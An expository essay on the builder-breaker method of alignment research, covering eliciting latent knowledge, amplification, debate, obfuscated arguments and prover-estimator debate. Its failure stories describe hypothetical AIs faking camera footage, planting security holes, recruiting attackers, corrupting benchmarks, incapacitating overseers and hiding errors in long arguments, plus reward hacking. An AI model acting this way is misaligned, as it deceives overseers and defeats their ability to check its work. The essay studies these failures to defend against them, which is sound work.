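# Builder-breaker counterexample search as a way of finding hard alignment problems

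## The rules of the game and what counts as a hard problem

Builder-breaker counterexample search is a method of theoretical research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. A builder proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training goes wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, works this way, and a single researcher often plays both roles in turn. The goal is a training method that nobody can break. In pursuing it, the players find difficulties that defeat one proposal after another. This raises the question of whether people can find hard alignment problems by following a procedure that others can learn, or whether finding them takes a rare talent.

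In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that he had worked out the lethal difficulties of advanced AI without anyone prompting him, and that he does not know how to train others to do the same. If he is right, a published set of rules will not produce more people who can foresee such dangers.

### How training picks a model

The basic problem, as the Alignment Research Center describes it on its website, is that machine-learning systems can behave as if they had goals that people find hard to understand or control. This happens because developers don't write out the rules by which a modern AI model works. The model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, that training sets. Developers choose a loss function, which summarizes the model's errors on a set of examples as one number, and then run gradient descent. The computer repeatedly calculates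 whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. With parameters θ, loss L and a small step size η, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ).

The developers' intentions enter that formula only through the examples and the loss, and a finite set of examples never determines a single function. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both have zero loss on the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but at x = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. Which function a training run finds depends on other things, such as the starting values of the parameters and any penalty on complicated functions that the developers have added (a regulariser).

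*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that made the game widely known, describes an AI that learns from human answers to questions about videos. One possible model gives the true answer, and another gives whatever answer a human would give after watching the video. If the humans answer every training question correctly, the two models have identical loss. If the humans make even one mistake, the second model has lower loss because it copies the mistake. The difference between the models starts to matter only later, when the AI is asked about videos that fool people.

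### Bayes nets

To argue about such cases on paper, the players must assume something about how an AI reasons. ARC usually assumes that it uses a Bayes net, a diagram of uncertain facts with an arrow from each fact to the facts that depend on it. Each fact also has a table of its probabilities given the facts that point to it.

In a simple example, a burglary affects whether a diamond is still in its room and whether someone has tampered with the camera. Together, these determine whether the camera shows a diamond. The chance of a burglary is 1%, burglars always take the diamond, and half of them rig the camera to show a fake picture of it. The camera therefore shows a diamond 99.5% of the time, made up of the 99% when there is no burglary and the 0.5% when a burglar has rigged it. Someone who sees a diamond on the screen should put the chance of a burglary at 0.5/99.5, or about half a percent.

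Suppose an AI can also detect an odd voltage on the camera cable. Tampering always causes this voltage, which otherwise occurs once in 100,000 cases. If the AI detects it while the camera shows a diamond, the chance of a burglary rises to 99.8%. A human who sees the same picture but has never heard of the voltage would still put the chance at 0.5%. The AI knows something important that the human can't learn from the screen, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report it.

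The computation needed to work out the probabilities behind an observation grows quickly. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible worlds to weigh, so any realistic reasoner has to approximate.

Christiano and colleagues at ARC assume that the AI reasons with one tidy Bayes net, though they don't expect this of a real neural network. They defend the assumption on the grounds that some part of an AI might reason roughly like this some of the time, that nothing in logic or physics forbids it, and that a training strategy that fails in so simple a case has a defect that messier cases seem unlikely to fix. They allow that messiness could change when a problem appears. As a caricature, they imagine a method that fails once a clean Bayes net has a billion parameters but doesn't fail until a trillion in a realistic, messy AI.

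### A round of the game

The report's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary AI that guards a diamond and that people can watch only through a camera. A round has five steps, illustrated here with the moves from the report's first round.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, meaning a recipe of data, loss function and model architecture. (Train the AI on questions that humans can answer with confidence, and hope that it will answer harder ones honestly too.)
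2. The breaker proposes a test case, a simplified hypothetical world with assumptions about how the AI and the humans reason. (Both use Bayes nets, but different ones.)
3. The builder describes the model that they hope training will produce in that world. (It translates what the AI's net contains into the terms of the human's net.)
4. The breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce instead. (It works out what a human would conclude from the video, and says that.)
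5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions, or by showing that training would find the good model after all.

If the builder wins the argument at step 5, play returns to step 2 and the breaker needs a new counterexample, which consists of a test case and its bad model. If the breaker wins, play returns to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. Christiano and colleagues add in a note that in practice they often go back to step 3 first, so that the builder can revise the hoped-for model, perhaps using ideas from the breaker's bad model.

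The objections at step 5 can succeed. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes finding an error in one of his own failure stories (his term for counterexamples before the ELK report). The story required a computer to simulate, in full physical detail, a world that contained the computer itself, which is impossible. He then found a more complicated version without that flaw, which again counted against the proposal.

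Both sides deliberately start out vague. The builder usually opens with a loose idea that could become many different strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. The builder has to fill in details only if that proves too hard for the breaker. Those details give the breaker a more definite target. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because she could write it out in full if anyone asked. They also set aside counterexamples that they expect ordinary regularisers to rule out, such as a model that fits training data from before 2022 by answering correctly until that year and then says "banana".

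### What the breaker has to show

In the ELK version of the game, the breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better, so an honest mistake does not count. First, the model must understand the question. To support this, the breaker can suppose that the model is able to predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words used in it. Second, the answer must be plainly wrong, and about something concrete that a human could easily grasp. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

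A thief who swaps the diamond for a convincing fake meets all of these conditions. The AI could hardly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond without taking the fake into account. A thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a poor counterexample, because people could argue about whether anyone had stolen anything.

The weak point in these rules is the word "know". Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of it and do not expect to get one before somebody solves the problem. They offer informal signs instead, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and helps the model achieve a lower loss. Ultimately they rely on human judgment, which they themselves call unsatisfactory. They defend this on the grounds that every approach they had looked at so far failed in ways that left little room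 for argument. That seems fair for the early rounds, although the same people played and judged them.

### Why the worst case

A counterexample has to be possible, and that is all. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked at what point a failure story becomes good enough to act on, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. This is a very low bar for the breaker. (Some later players have asked for likely failures instead.)

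ARC sets the bar there mainly because a strategy that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, for instance because it relied on people catching the AI's tricks. If progress is fast, there may be few clear warnings and no time to invent a replacement. Christiano and colleagues therefore want strategies that keep working however large models get and whatever they learn.

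The worst case may also be easier to work on, which is a practical and less obvious reason to focus on it. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails usually takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. The story can be simple or extreme, because the algorithm is supposed to work in those cases too, and the researcher does not have to guess what future AI will look like. One reader of *My research methodology* objected that the speed is misleading, since a worst-case solution has to survive every plausible story and not just the ones that come quickly to mind. This objection is strong at the end of the search, when the breaker has run out of ideas and can't tell whether the algorithm is safe or they have missed a counterexample. It is much weaker at the beginning, when the breaker can find a counterexample to a proposal within an afternoon.

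The method throws away ideas that might have worked. ARC acknowledges on its website that the approach could completely miss strategies that exploit some helpful structure in real models. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on side by side.

A builder's proposal must also compete with an unaligned benchmark, the ordinary AI system that a developer would build without worrying about safety. A competitive proposal needs only a little more computation than the benchmark and performs about as well. Ideally the extra computation grows more slowly than the benchmark's, so that safety takes a shrinking share of the total as models grow. If the unsafe system needs much less computation or is much more capable, somebody will probably deploy it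 anyway. This rules out simply avoiding powerful systems, as well as having assistants explain everything the AI knows to its overseers if the explaining takes far more computation than the AI did. Christiano notes that it matters a great deal whether an aligned system needs 1.01 times as much computation as the benchmark or 101 times, and that only experiments can settle such numbers. The breaker can thus win by showing that a strategy is unsafe or that it needs too much computation.

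### Two ways to succeed

The preferred result is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story despite years of trying. It would be meant to prevent what Christiano calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. In 2021 he put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25–50%. It would still not come with a proof of safety, and he expected the engineering that followed to take far more work than the theory.

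His other "victory condition" applies when the builder has run out of ideas and failure stories have accumulated. He first rechecks the stories in more detail for contradictions. If a story depends on something he is willing to assume away, he states that assumption and drops the story. He then tries to combine the remaining stories into a single account of why alignment might be impossible. For ELK, the corresponding result would be a test case that defeats every algorithm the players can think of and makes them doubt whether a solution exists.

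A hard problem defeats a whole family of strategies and can be stated without mentioning any of them. A counterexample to one proposal may show only that the proposal was careless. A hard problem may still be solvable, and the next builder can learn from it what a serious proposal has to deal with.

### How far the comparison with computer science goes

Christiano models this approach on theoretical computer science, where researchers routinely judge an algorithm by the input on which it does worst. His example of a hard input is a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges) that consists of two dense clusters linked by only two edges. He doesn't name an algorithm that fails on it, but one that inspects a small random sample of edges to find out whether the clusters are connected usually would. Suppose each cluster has 100 points, all connected to one another, so that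 the graph has 9,902 edges. An algorithm that inspects 100 of them at random will miss both links about 98% of the time, and it would have to inspect about 2,900 to have even odds of finding one. Changing how the algorithm processes its sample won't help, because the sample usually contains neither link. A case designed to defeat one algorithm therefore defeats every algorithm that relies on a small random sample, and ARC hopes to get from counterexamples to hard problems in the same way.

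Early modern cryptography is a closer match, because its researchers started without firm definitions. According to Christiano, they told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and gradually turned these into definitions such as semantic security (roughly, that an eavesdropper with limited computing power gains nothing useful from seeing the encrypted message). But Wei Dai commented on the post that the history of cryptography had made him much more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano answered that he might become more pessimistic too if he went through concrete cases where expert analyses had gone wrong in subtle ways. In his experience, theorists can usually describe the possible attacks on a system in advance, and failures happen because nobody made security a priority.

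The back-and-forth between builder and breaker also has a precedent in distributed computing. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, surveyed proofs that certain tasks are impossible, or would take prohibitive resources, for groups of computers that have to coordinate. She advised looking for an algorithm and for a proof that none exists, switching whenever one gets stuck. Her own intuition about which she would find had been wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues once tried to prove that n programs could not take fair turns using a shared variable with fewer than n possible values. Every attempt failed, but the reasons for the failures suggested what a working algorithm would need, and they built one that used only about n/2 values. Conversely, the reason one algorithm fails sometimes generalises into a limit on all of them.

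Lynch found that all hundred or so proofs rest on a single idea. If a computer receives the same information in two different situations, it will act the same way in both, even when they require different actions. The basic ELK counterexample is very similar, with the loss function in place of the computer. An honest model and an imitator of humans give the same answers in training, so the loss cannot separate them. The match isn't exact, since gradient descent may still favour one of the two for reasons unrelated to the loss. Builders try to exploit this difference with regularisers.

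The comparison with theoretical computer science is imperfect because a computer scientist can list every point and edge of a graph, while nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Christiano concedes this and says that traditional theorists therefore have better-grounded intuitions about what counts as a hard case. He considers it mostly a difference of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole graph either, and the important parts of a failure story can often be made quite exact.

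He is probably right about breaking a single proposal, since one clear failure is enough and missing details about the rest of the world seldom change it. But according to Lynch, an impossibility proof makes no sense without a formal model, even though people can design algorithms without one. The first result in her survey is a small theorem about two programs sharing a variable with two possible values, yet it took a major effort to define what the programs were allowed to do and what counted as success. She also warns that it is easy to state a problem so strongly that it becomes impossible for trivial reasons. ARC guards against this by counting only plain, knowing falsehoods as failures, but it has no formal model of "an AI trained in any way whatever". A hard problem found through the game is therefore a conjecture about what future builders will be unable to get around, and a clever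 builder can still overturn it.

### How to judge the cases

The basic test of a hard problem is whether it persists beyond the proposal that first exposed it. If the builder could fix the proposal with a small change, the breaker had found a bug. A difficulty that recurred in later proposals that worked differently has a better claim to be a hard problem.

Novelty needs checking separately, because a procedure might be good at sharpening known problems but poor at finding new ones. Christiano describes much of his own progress as rediscovering things other people already knew. He and his colleagues give significant credit for one of the ELK report's central problems to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, who were interested in it long before ARC was. They also relate their method to the "methodology of foreseeable difficulties" that Yudkowsky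 described in 2015. They say that theirs deals more with day-to-day research and is more open to strange counterexamples, and they do not claim that their method is needed to align powerful AI.

The remaining test, and the one most relevant to Yudkowsky's claim, is who could have found the problem. Christiano had been thinking about alignment for years before he wrote the rules down, so we can't tell whether his successes as a breaker were due to the rules or to him. Better evidence against Yudkowsky's claim would be a newcomer who learned the game from the published report and then broke a proposal its authors had thought promising, or found a difficulty they had missed.

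## Early failure stories: human feedback, amplification and debate

Christiano illustrated the game in *My research methodology* with three algorithms. The second and third were each meant to avoid the failure found in the one before. In all three failure stories, an AI knows something about the world that its human supervisors can't see.

### Human feedback on predicted video

The simplest algorithm relies on human ratings. The AI receives video from cameras and acts through motors. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate how good each future looks, and the developers train a second model to predict those ratings. To act, the AI searches for the action sequence a with the highest predicted rating, R(V(a)), where V(a) is the predicted video and R is the rating model.

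That expression does not refer to anything that happens off camera. In Christiano's failure story, the predictor comes to understand the world better than the raters. Some plans gain influence in ways that are obvious to the predictor but that no human would notice in a video. The AI can use that influence to hack the cameras and show a fake future, which can look better than any future it could really bring about. Suppose the raters would give the best honest plan 8 out of 10 and a plan with faked footage 10. A thorough search will select the faked one, even though nobody designed the AI to want to deceive.

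Christiano tested such a story by adding detail. Perhaps the developers asked the AI to design a new computing cluster. The AI sets some configuration files in a way that leaves security holes nobody understands, then sends a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker, who corrupts the benchmarks the developers use to judge the cluster. None of these details contradicted anything known about the world, though any of them could have. Christiano thought that failures of this kind were pretty likely eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off, but the worst-case standard required only that they be possible.

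A human reader, by definition, can't imagine a trick that no human would notice. One commenter therefore imagined dim-witted goblins who build an AI as clever as an average person and reward it for the assembled furniture they see in its videos. The goblins lose track of anything hidden for a couple of minutes, so the AI blocks their view and drags in finished furniture from the office next door. The goblins conclude that it can create furniture by magic, and they keep restocking the office without knowing why its furniture disappears.

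### Amplification, debate and inaccessible information

The natural fix is to give the raters AI assistants, which could point out consequences the raters had missed in a plan. Amplification is one way to build such assistants. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does a larger task by handing parts of it to that model, and the developers train a new model to imitate the person and the helper together. They repeat this many times. If each person hands out ten parts, the seventh model imitates an organisation of 1,111,111 people.

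Debate pursues the same goal through competition. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the AIs train through self-play. The hope is that if one AI lies, its opponent will point out the false step, so the judge has to check only that step and not the whole argument.

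Christiano's failure story for this whole family of algorithms comes from his 2020 post "Inaccessible information". An AI learns to model the world by gradient descent on a vast amount of video. The model mixes low-level physics with high-level abstractions, and it predicts more than the cameras show, such as what code is running on someone's computer. Those predictions are valuable and irreplaceable. But the search that found the model took far more computation than the AI can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results were too numerous and complex to store in the AI's parameters. A team of assistants therefore can't retrace the search in small steps, and a debater can't show the judge why the model deserves trust.

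A more familiar example is an AI that has learned a foreign language by reading a large amount of text. It may translate the language well, but the evidence for what a word means is spread over millions of sentences, so a person who doesn't know the language can't check the translation. Splitting the work among many such people helps only if somebody can supply statistics that summarise each half of the text, and the AI hasn't stored those statistics and doesn't have time to recompute them.

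Information is inaccessible in this sense when an AI has it and uses it, but people can neither check it directly nor reach it by breaking the question into parts. Developers who refuse to use a model that relies on such information will lose to competitors who use one. If they do use it, the AI may choose a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view hack the cameras, and the assistants can't warn anyone. The original failure also occurs with this very different algorithm, which suggests that it is more than a bug in human ratings.

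Barnes and Christiano later distinguished between knowing something by reasoning step by step and knowing it by generalising from data. Amplification and debate are suited to checking step-by-step reasoning, but inaccessible information comes from generalising, so the next proposal changed how the AI learns from data.

### Imitative generalization and a story that needed repair

Ordinary training searches among models that mostly make no sense to humans. Imitative generalization searches only among descriptions of the world that a human could understand, perhaps with assistants' help. It looks for a description that the human finds plausible and that lets the human predict the data, for instance the next pixel of a video. One way to score a description z against data D is

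log P(z) + log P(D | z),

where P(z) is how plausible the human finds z, and P(D | z) is the probability that a human relying on z would have given to the data. For an unknown language, z might be a grammar and a dictionary. For the video, Christiano hoped that z would let a person both predict the pixels and work out whether someone had hacked the camera.

To break this, he imagined an AI that models the world as atoms and predicts what people do by simulating their atoms. The training data are stored on a computer, which is also made of atoms, and the AI learns a simple way to read the data off the simulated computer. It never has to learn which atoms make up a person or a camera.

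A description that lets a human predict the video this well must contain all the low-level facts. Suppose we add a sentence h that links them to something people care about, such as "this cluster of atoms is a thief". The human could already predict the data, so log P(D | z) stays the same. But z and h together can't be more probable than z alone, so the score falls. Even if the human considers h 90% likely given z, adding it lowers the score by log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Training therefore favours a description without h, and the human can predict the video very well without knowing whether there was a thief.

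This is the story in which Christiano found an error. The simulated world would have to contain the computer that simulates it, and a computer has far too few bits to track its own atoms. A kilogram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms, while a terabyte of storage holds 8 × 10¹² bits, less than one bit for every two trillion atoms.

The repaired story drops the full simulation. The AI has to model some parts of the world roughly, at a high level, but its concepts can still be lower-level than human ones or, more realistically, simple but alien. The calculation about h works as before. As long as the AI's concepts predict the data without help from human ones, a sentence that connects the two lowers the score. The story's essential assumption was therefore that good predictions don't require human concepts, not that the AI simulates atoms. Christiano and his colleagues later made the mismatch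 between AI and human concepts central to the ELK report.

However, the repair also made the story harder to refute, because it replaced a claim about simulating every atom, which physics might contradict, with one about alien concepts that was too vague to check. Christiano admitted that more detail might reveal new contradictions, though he had thought about the story enough to believe it could probably happen. He claimed only that it broke the most obvious versions of imitative generalization. A builder could still fairly ask for a worked example of such concepts before giving up on the other versions.

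Real neural networks don't simulate atoms or reason with a single tidy Bayes net, but Christiano doubted that their messiness would make a failed strategy work. A bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part with a desirable property, such as a neuron whose behaviour is easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. The good parts help little if a hidden part can do the damage. He did rule out stories in which the model fails only because it is too weak, for instance if it can't speak or has no rough idea of what humans want.

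### How debaters hid their mistakes

Christiano could develop those stories without experiments, but a further problem with debate became clear when people tried it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Such judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the harder debate problems on their own.

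The experiments were in effect a live builder-breaker game, with the rules of debate as the proposal. Debaters defending wrong answers found ways to exploit the rules, and the researchers changed the rules in response. When dishonest debaters dodged questions, the researchers made both sides list explicit claims and objections, then continued the debate on one of them. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute. Because the debaters were human and couldn't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

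Debates about probabilities needed a different fix. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored debaters by how much evidence the outcome gave for one over the other. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so it loses nearly 0.09 points on average.

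Barnes and Christiano had no such fix for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain very few mistakes, and neither debater knows where the mistakes are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Formal logic provides a way to hide one mistake among many assertions. To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose a statement A that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false, then assert both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one assertion is wrong, and nobody knows which. The debater can then defend A by choosing another uncertain statement B and asserting "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Both are true if A is true,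 and exactly one is false if A is false. Splitting "if A, then F" the same way gives four assertions with one mistake among them. After twenty rounds of splitting, there are 1,048,576 assertions, still with a single mistake.

For ordinary subjects, the strategy is less precise. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues for it and repeats the process until they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to make the conclusion easy to defend.

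As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The only way to find the flaw seemed to be to check every step. Barnes told a commenter that they hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the errors. The experiments are therefore good evidence that capable people got stuck, but weaker evidence about how often experts would.

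Honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. When every step of a long argument must be right, the honest debater says that each step is almost certainly correct, and the dishonest one replies that there is surely an error somewhere. A thousand independent steps that are each 99.9% likely to be correct have only a 37% chance of all being correct. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, about 30 steps covered less than half of the argument tree, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the right side.

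An expert might suspect the dishonest argument because it approaches the problem in a needlessly messy way. But that suspicion comes from having solved many problems, and the expert may not be able to justify it to a layperson step by step. Honest debaters can't simply present their own reasoning either, because it often relies on shortcuts that the judge has no reason to trust.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if searching it at random would expose its flaws, so it must be small enough to search or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't overturn it. The 2018 analysis had been much more optimistic. It showed that a judge with little time could supervise answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. But this result assumed debaters with unlimited computing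 power. With realistic debaters, the guarantee covers roughly only the problems whose whole proof a debater can write out for the judge to check.

Amplification has the same weakness. Someone can split a question into parts that the model doesn't know how to answer, and people can't always tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions. Both strategies therefore face the same general problem: when checking an argument requires finding a rare mistake, being able to produce the argument doesn't guarantee being able to check it.

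Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate might require too much computation, and Barnes and Christiano did not claim to have discovered this problem. Their new finding was that dishonest human debaters can often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, and in ways that are hard to tell from honest play. The experiments were most useful for showing which known objection mattered. Christiano later said that these issues with debate "should have been obvious in advance", but that there had been too many possibly broken things to give each the attention it deserved.

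### Prover-estimator debate

A debater often can't avoid the problem by writing out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explains that the version of a computation that a human can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that an AI can judge is short.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to change who has to find the mistake in a long argument, while still having the debate follow only a short path through it. In their protocol, a prover defends an answer and an estimator only gives probabilities.

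1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original question, the prover wins points for having bet in the right direction and loses points for having bet in the wrong one.
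4. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it, with higher stakes each time.
5. At the last level, a human judges the remaining claim, and this judgement settles the final bet.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In ordinary debate, the opponent has to find the false one. Here, the estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, and the prover has to find a probability that is badly wrong. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to about one point, so obfuscation helps the prover very little.

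The theorem bounds the prover's average payoff in terms of d, the number of levels, and ρ, a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable enough, the prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. If a prover answers only a fraction p of questions correctly, some estimator can hold its average payoff to p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error η. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest prover earns at least 1/256, while some estimator can hold a prover that is right on 80% of questions to 0.8/256 plus η. Training that reaches the right equilibrium should therefore favour correct answers.

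The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the extra amount contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The theorem proves only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure in the proof can't be run in practice because it requires the true answers, so real training would have to find the estimator another way.

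The crucial assumption is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose a claim depends on whether most studies support a drug, and two-thirds do. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If a claim instead requires 99 subclaims all to be true, one mistake is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 99.

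Long chains of this second sort caused the trouble in the physics debates. When the honest prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects that argument along with dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and reserve the protocol for fuzzier evidence. The technical work impressed Barnes, but she didn't think it should change minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since it is easy to be safe by rejecting both.

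The first version of the theorem, in an early preprint, was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is given others). Three complexity theorists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error, fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own, and joined the paper as authors. Outsiders can therefore find and fix errors in this area, at least when they have expert training and a precise statement to check.

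The same three, with Brown-Cohen, then found a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater may object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the first debater loses. If it doesn't object, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and play continues on that subclaim. The second debater never needs to know where the mistake is.

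Suppose the first debater falsely claims that a two-thirds majority of 99 papers is favourable. A paper picked at random from those said to be favourable has about a one-in-four chance of being misreported. With three such levels, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching the liar, while checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. But if the first debater says that 50 of the 99 papers are favourable, one bad paper would change the result, so they lose even if they are telling the truth.

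Li and colleagues also proved that this restriction is hard to avoid. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, any method that can only question a human judge needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d to check the argument reliably. For a chain in which everything must be right, this is no better than searching the whole tree. The limit holds even if the opponent is honest and helps the judge. The theorem formalizes a version of the difficulty that human debaters had with physics problems six years earlier. It assumes that the bottom-level questions are all different and that the method learns about human judgement only by asking, and a future builder can try to avoid these assumptions.

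Evidence from trained AI systems is more mixed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with language models, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. Debate in general did better in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which compares it with training a single model directly on an AI judge's rewards. On mathematics tasks, the single model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell, and debate training reduced this problem. Because those experiments measured only accuracy on mathematics problems, they don't settle how well debate copes with a flaw hidden in a long argument.

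### When to give up on an algorithm

Rohin Shah had a particular case in mind when he asked how good a failure story has to be. He recalled that, in about 2016, people had already objected that amplification would struggle with translation when each person knew only one of the languages, or with reproducing brilliant flashes of insight. To him, "Inaccessible information" mostly stated the same objection more clearly and generally. Why had it become decisive only later? (Another commenter had raised translation in a 2016 thread, but thought that version different enough to leave the connection uncertain.)

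Christiano replied that he had almost always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail. He remembered discussing translation at a workshop, he thought in 2016. He hoped then that the learning could take place inside the tree of assistants, so the objection seemed to identify a big open problem rather than a fatal one. Until mid-2017, he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He added that there is no clear line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it.

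Christiano's move to applied work in 2016 caused some of the delay. He also hadn't yet understood exactly what an algorithm must do to be safe in the worst case, and he had to work through many examples before he felt confident about it. Irving, who discussed these issues with him, was never as worried, partly because he wanted something good enough to work in practice. The two could agree that a failure story was possible and still disagree about whether to abandon the algorithm.

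Shah also raised a more basic question about why one generic failure story doesn't count against every algorithm. In that story, the designers overlook some circumstance, the model has learned a habit that fails in that circumstance, and disaster follows. Christiano said that he starts from roughly that story and makes it more concrete by asking what kind of model training produced, why it did well on the training data and why it would kill people later. Then he attacks his own story, for instance by looking for a different model that does even better in training or is easier to learn. He can't go as far as specifying a billion parameters, so after a limited number of attempts he accepts that the story is plausible enough.

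Christiano conceded that this involves discretion and that the method is "certainly not mechanical". Shah, an experienced alignment researcher, said he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions yet, though he meant this as a comment on his own abilities, not on the quality of the method.

The method is therefore only partly a procedure. Anyone can describe the bad model, explain why training would produce it and look for contradictions. But no rule determines how much detail is enough, or when a builder should stop patching an algorithm and start again. This partly supports Yudkowsky's case, because a skill that depends on one person's intuitions is hard to teach. Yet several people had noticed the trouble with translation by about 2016, and others had warned about intractable debates before Barnes and Christiano ran into them. Noticing these problems doesn't seem to have required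 a unique talent. It took years to recognise how much they ruled out, and Christiano offered no rule that would have made this faster.

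## Eliciting latent knowledge: better training data and mismatched concepts

The vault in the ELK report is a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop even very sophisticated thieves. Its owner doesn't know how to operate it, so an AI does. Like the simplest algorithm in Christiano's earlier post, the AI uses a predictor to forecast what the camera will show and picks the actions whose video people would rate highest. Some action sequences stop the thief, but others produce video that looks just as good while letting the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

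The owner could install more cameras, or cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues consider this sensible but not enough. A sufficiently capable AI might get around any number of sensors, and they don't want people to need ever more sensors to protect themselves from their own AI. Sending someone to look has the same weakness, because in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report in their place. Christiano and colleagues would rather get the AI to tell people what it knows.

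### The reporter and its two possible methods

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the predictor as working in two stages. It first figures out what is going on, then turns that into a video. The reporter is an added part of the network that uses the results of the first stage to answer questions in ordinary language. If it honestly answers "no" to "Is the diamond still in the room?", the raters can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would work.

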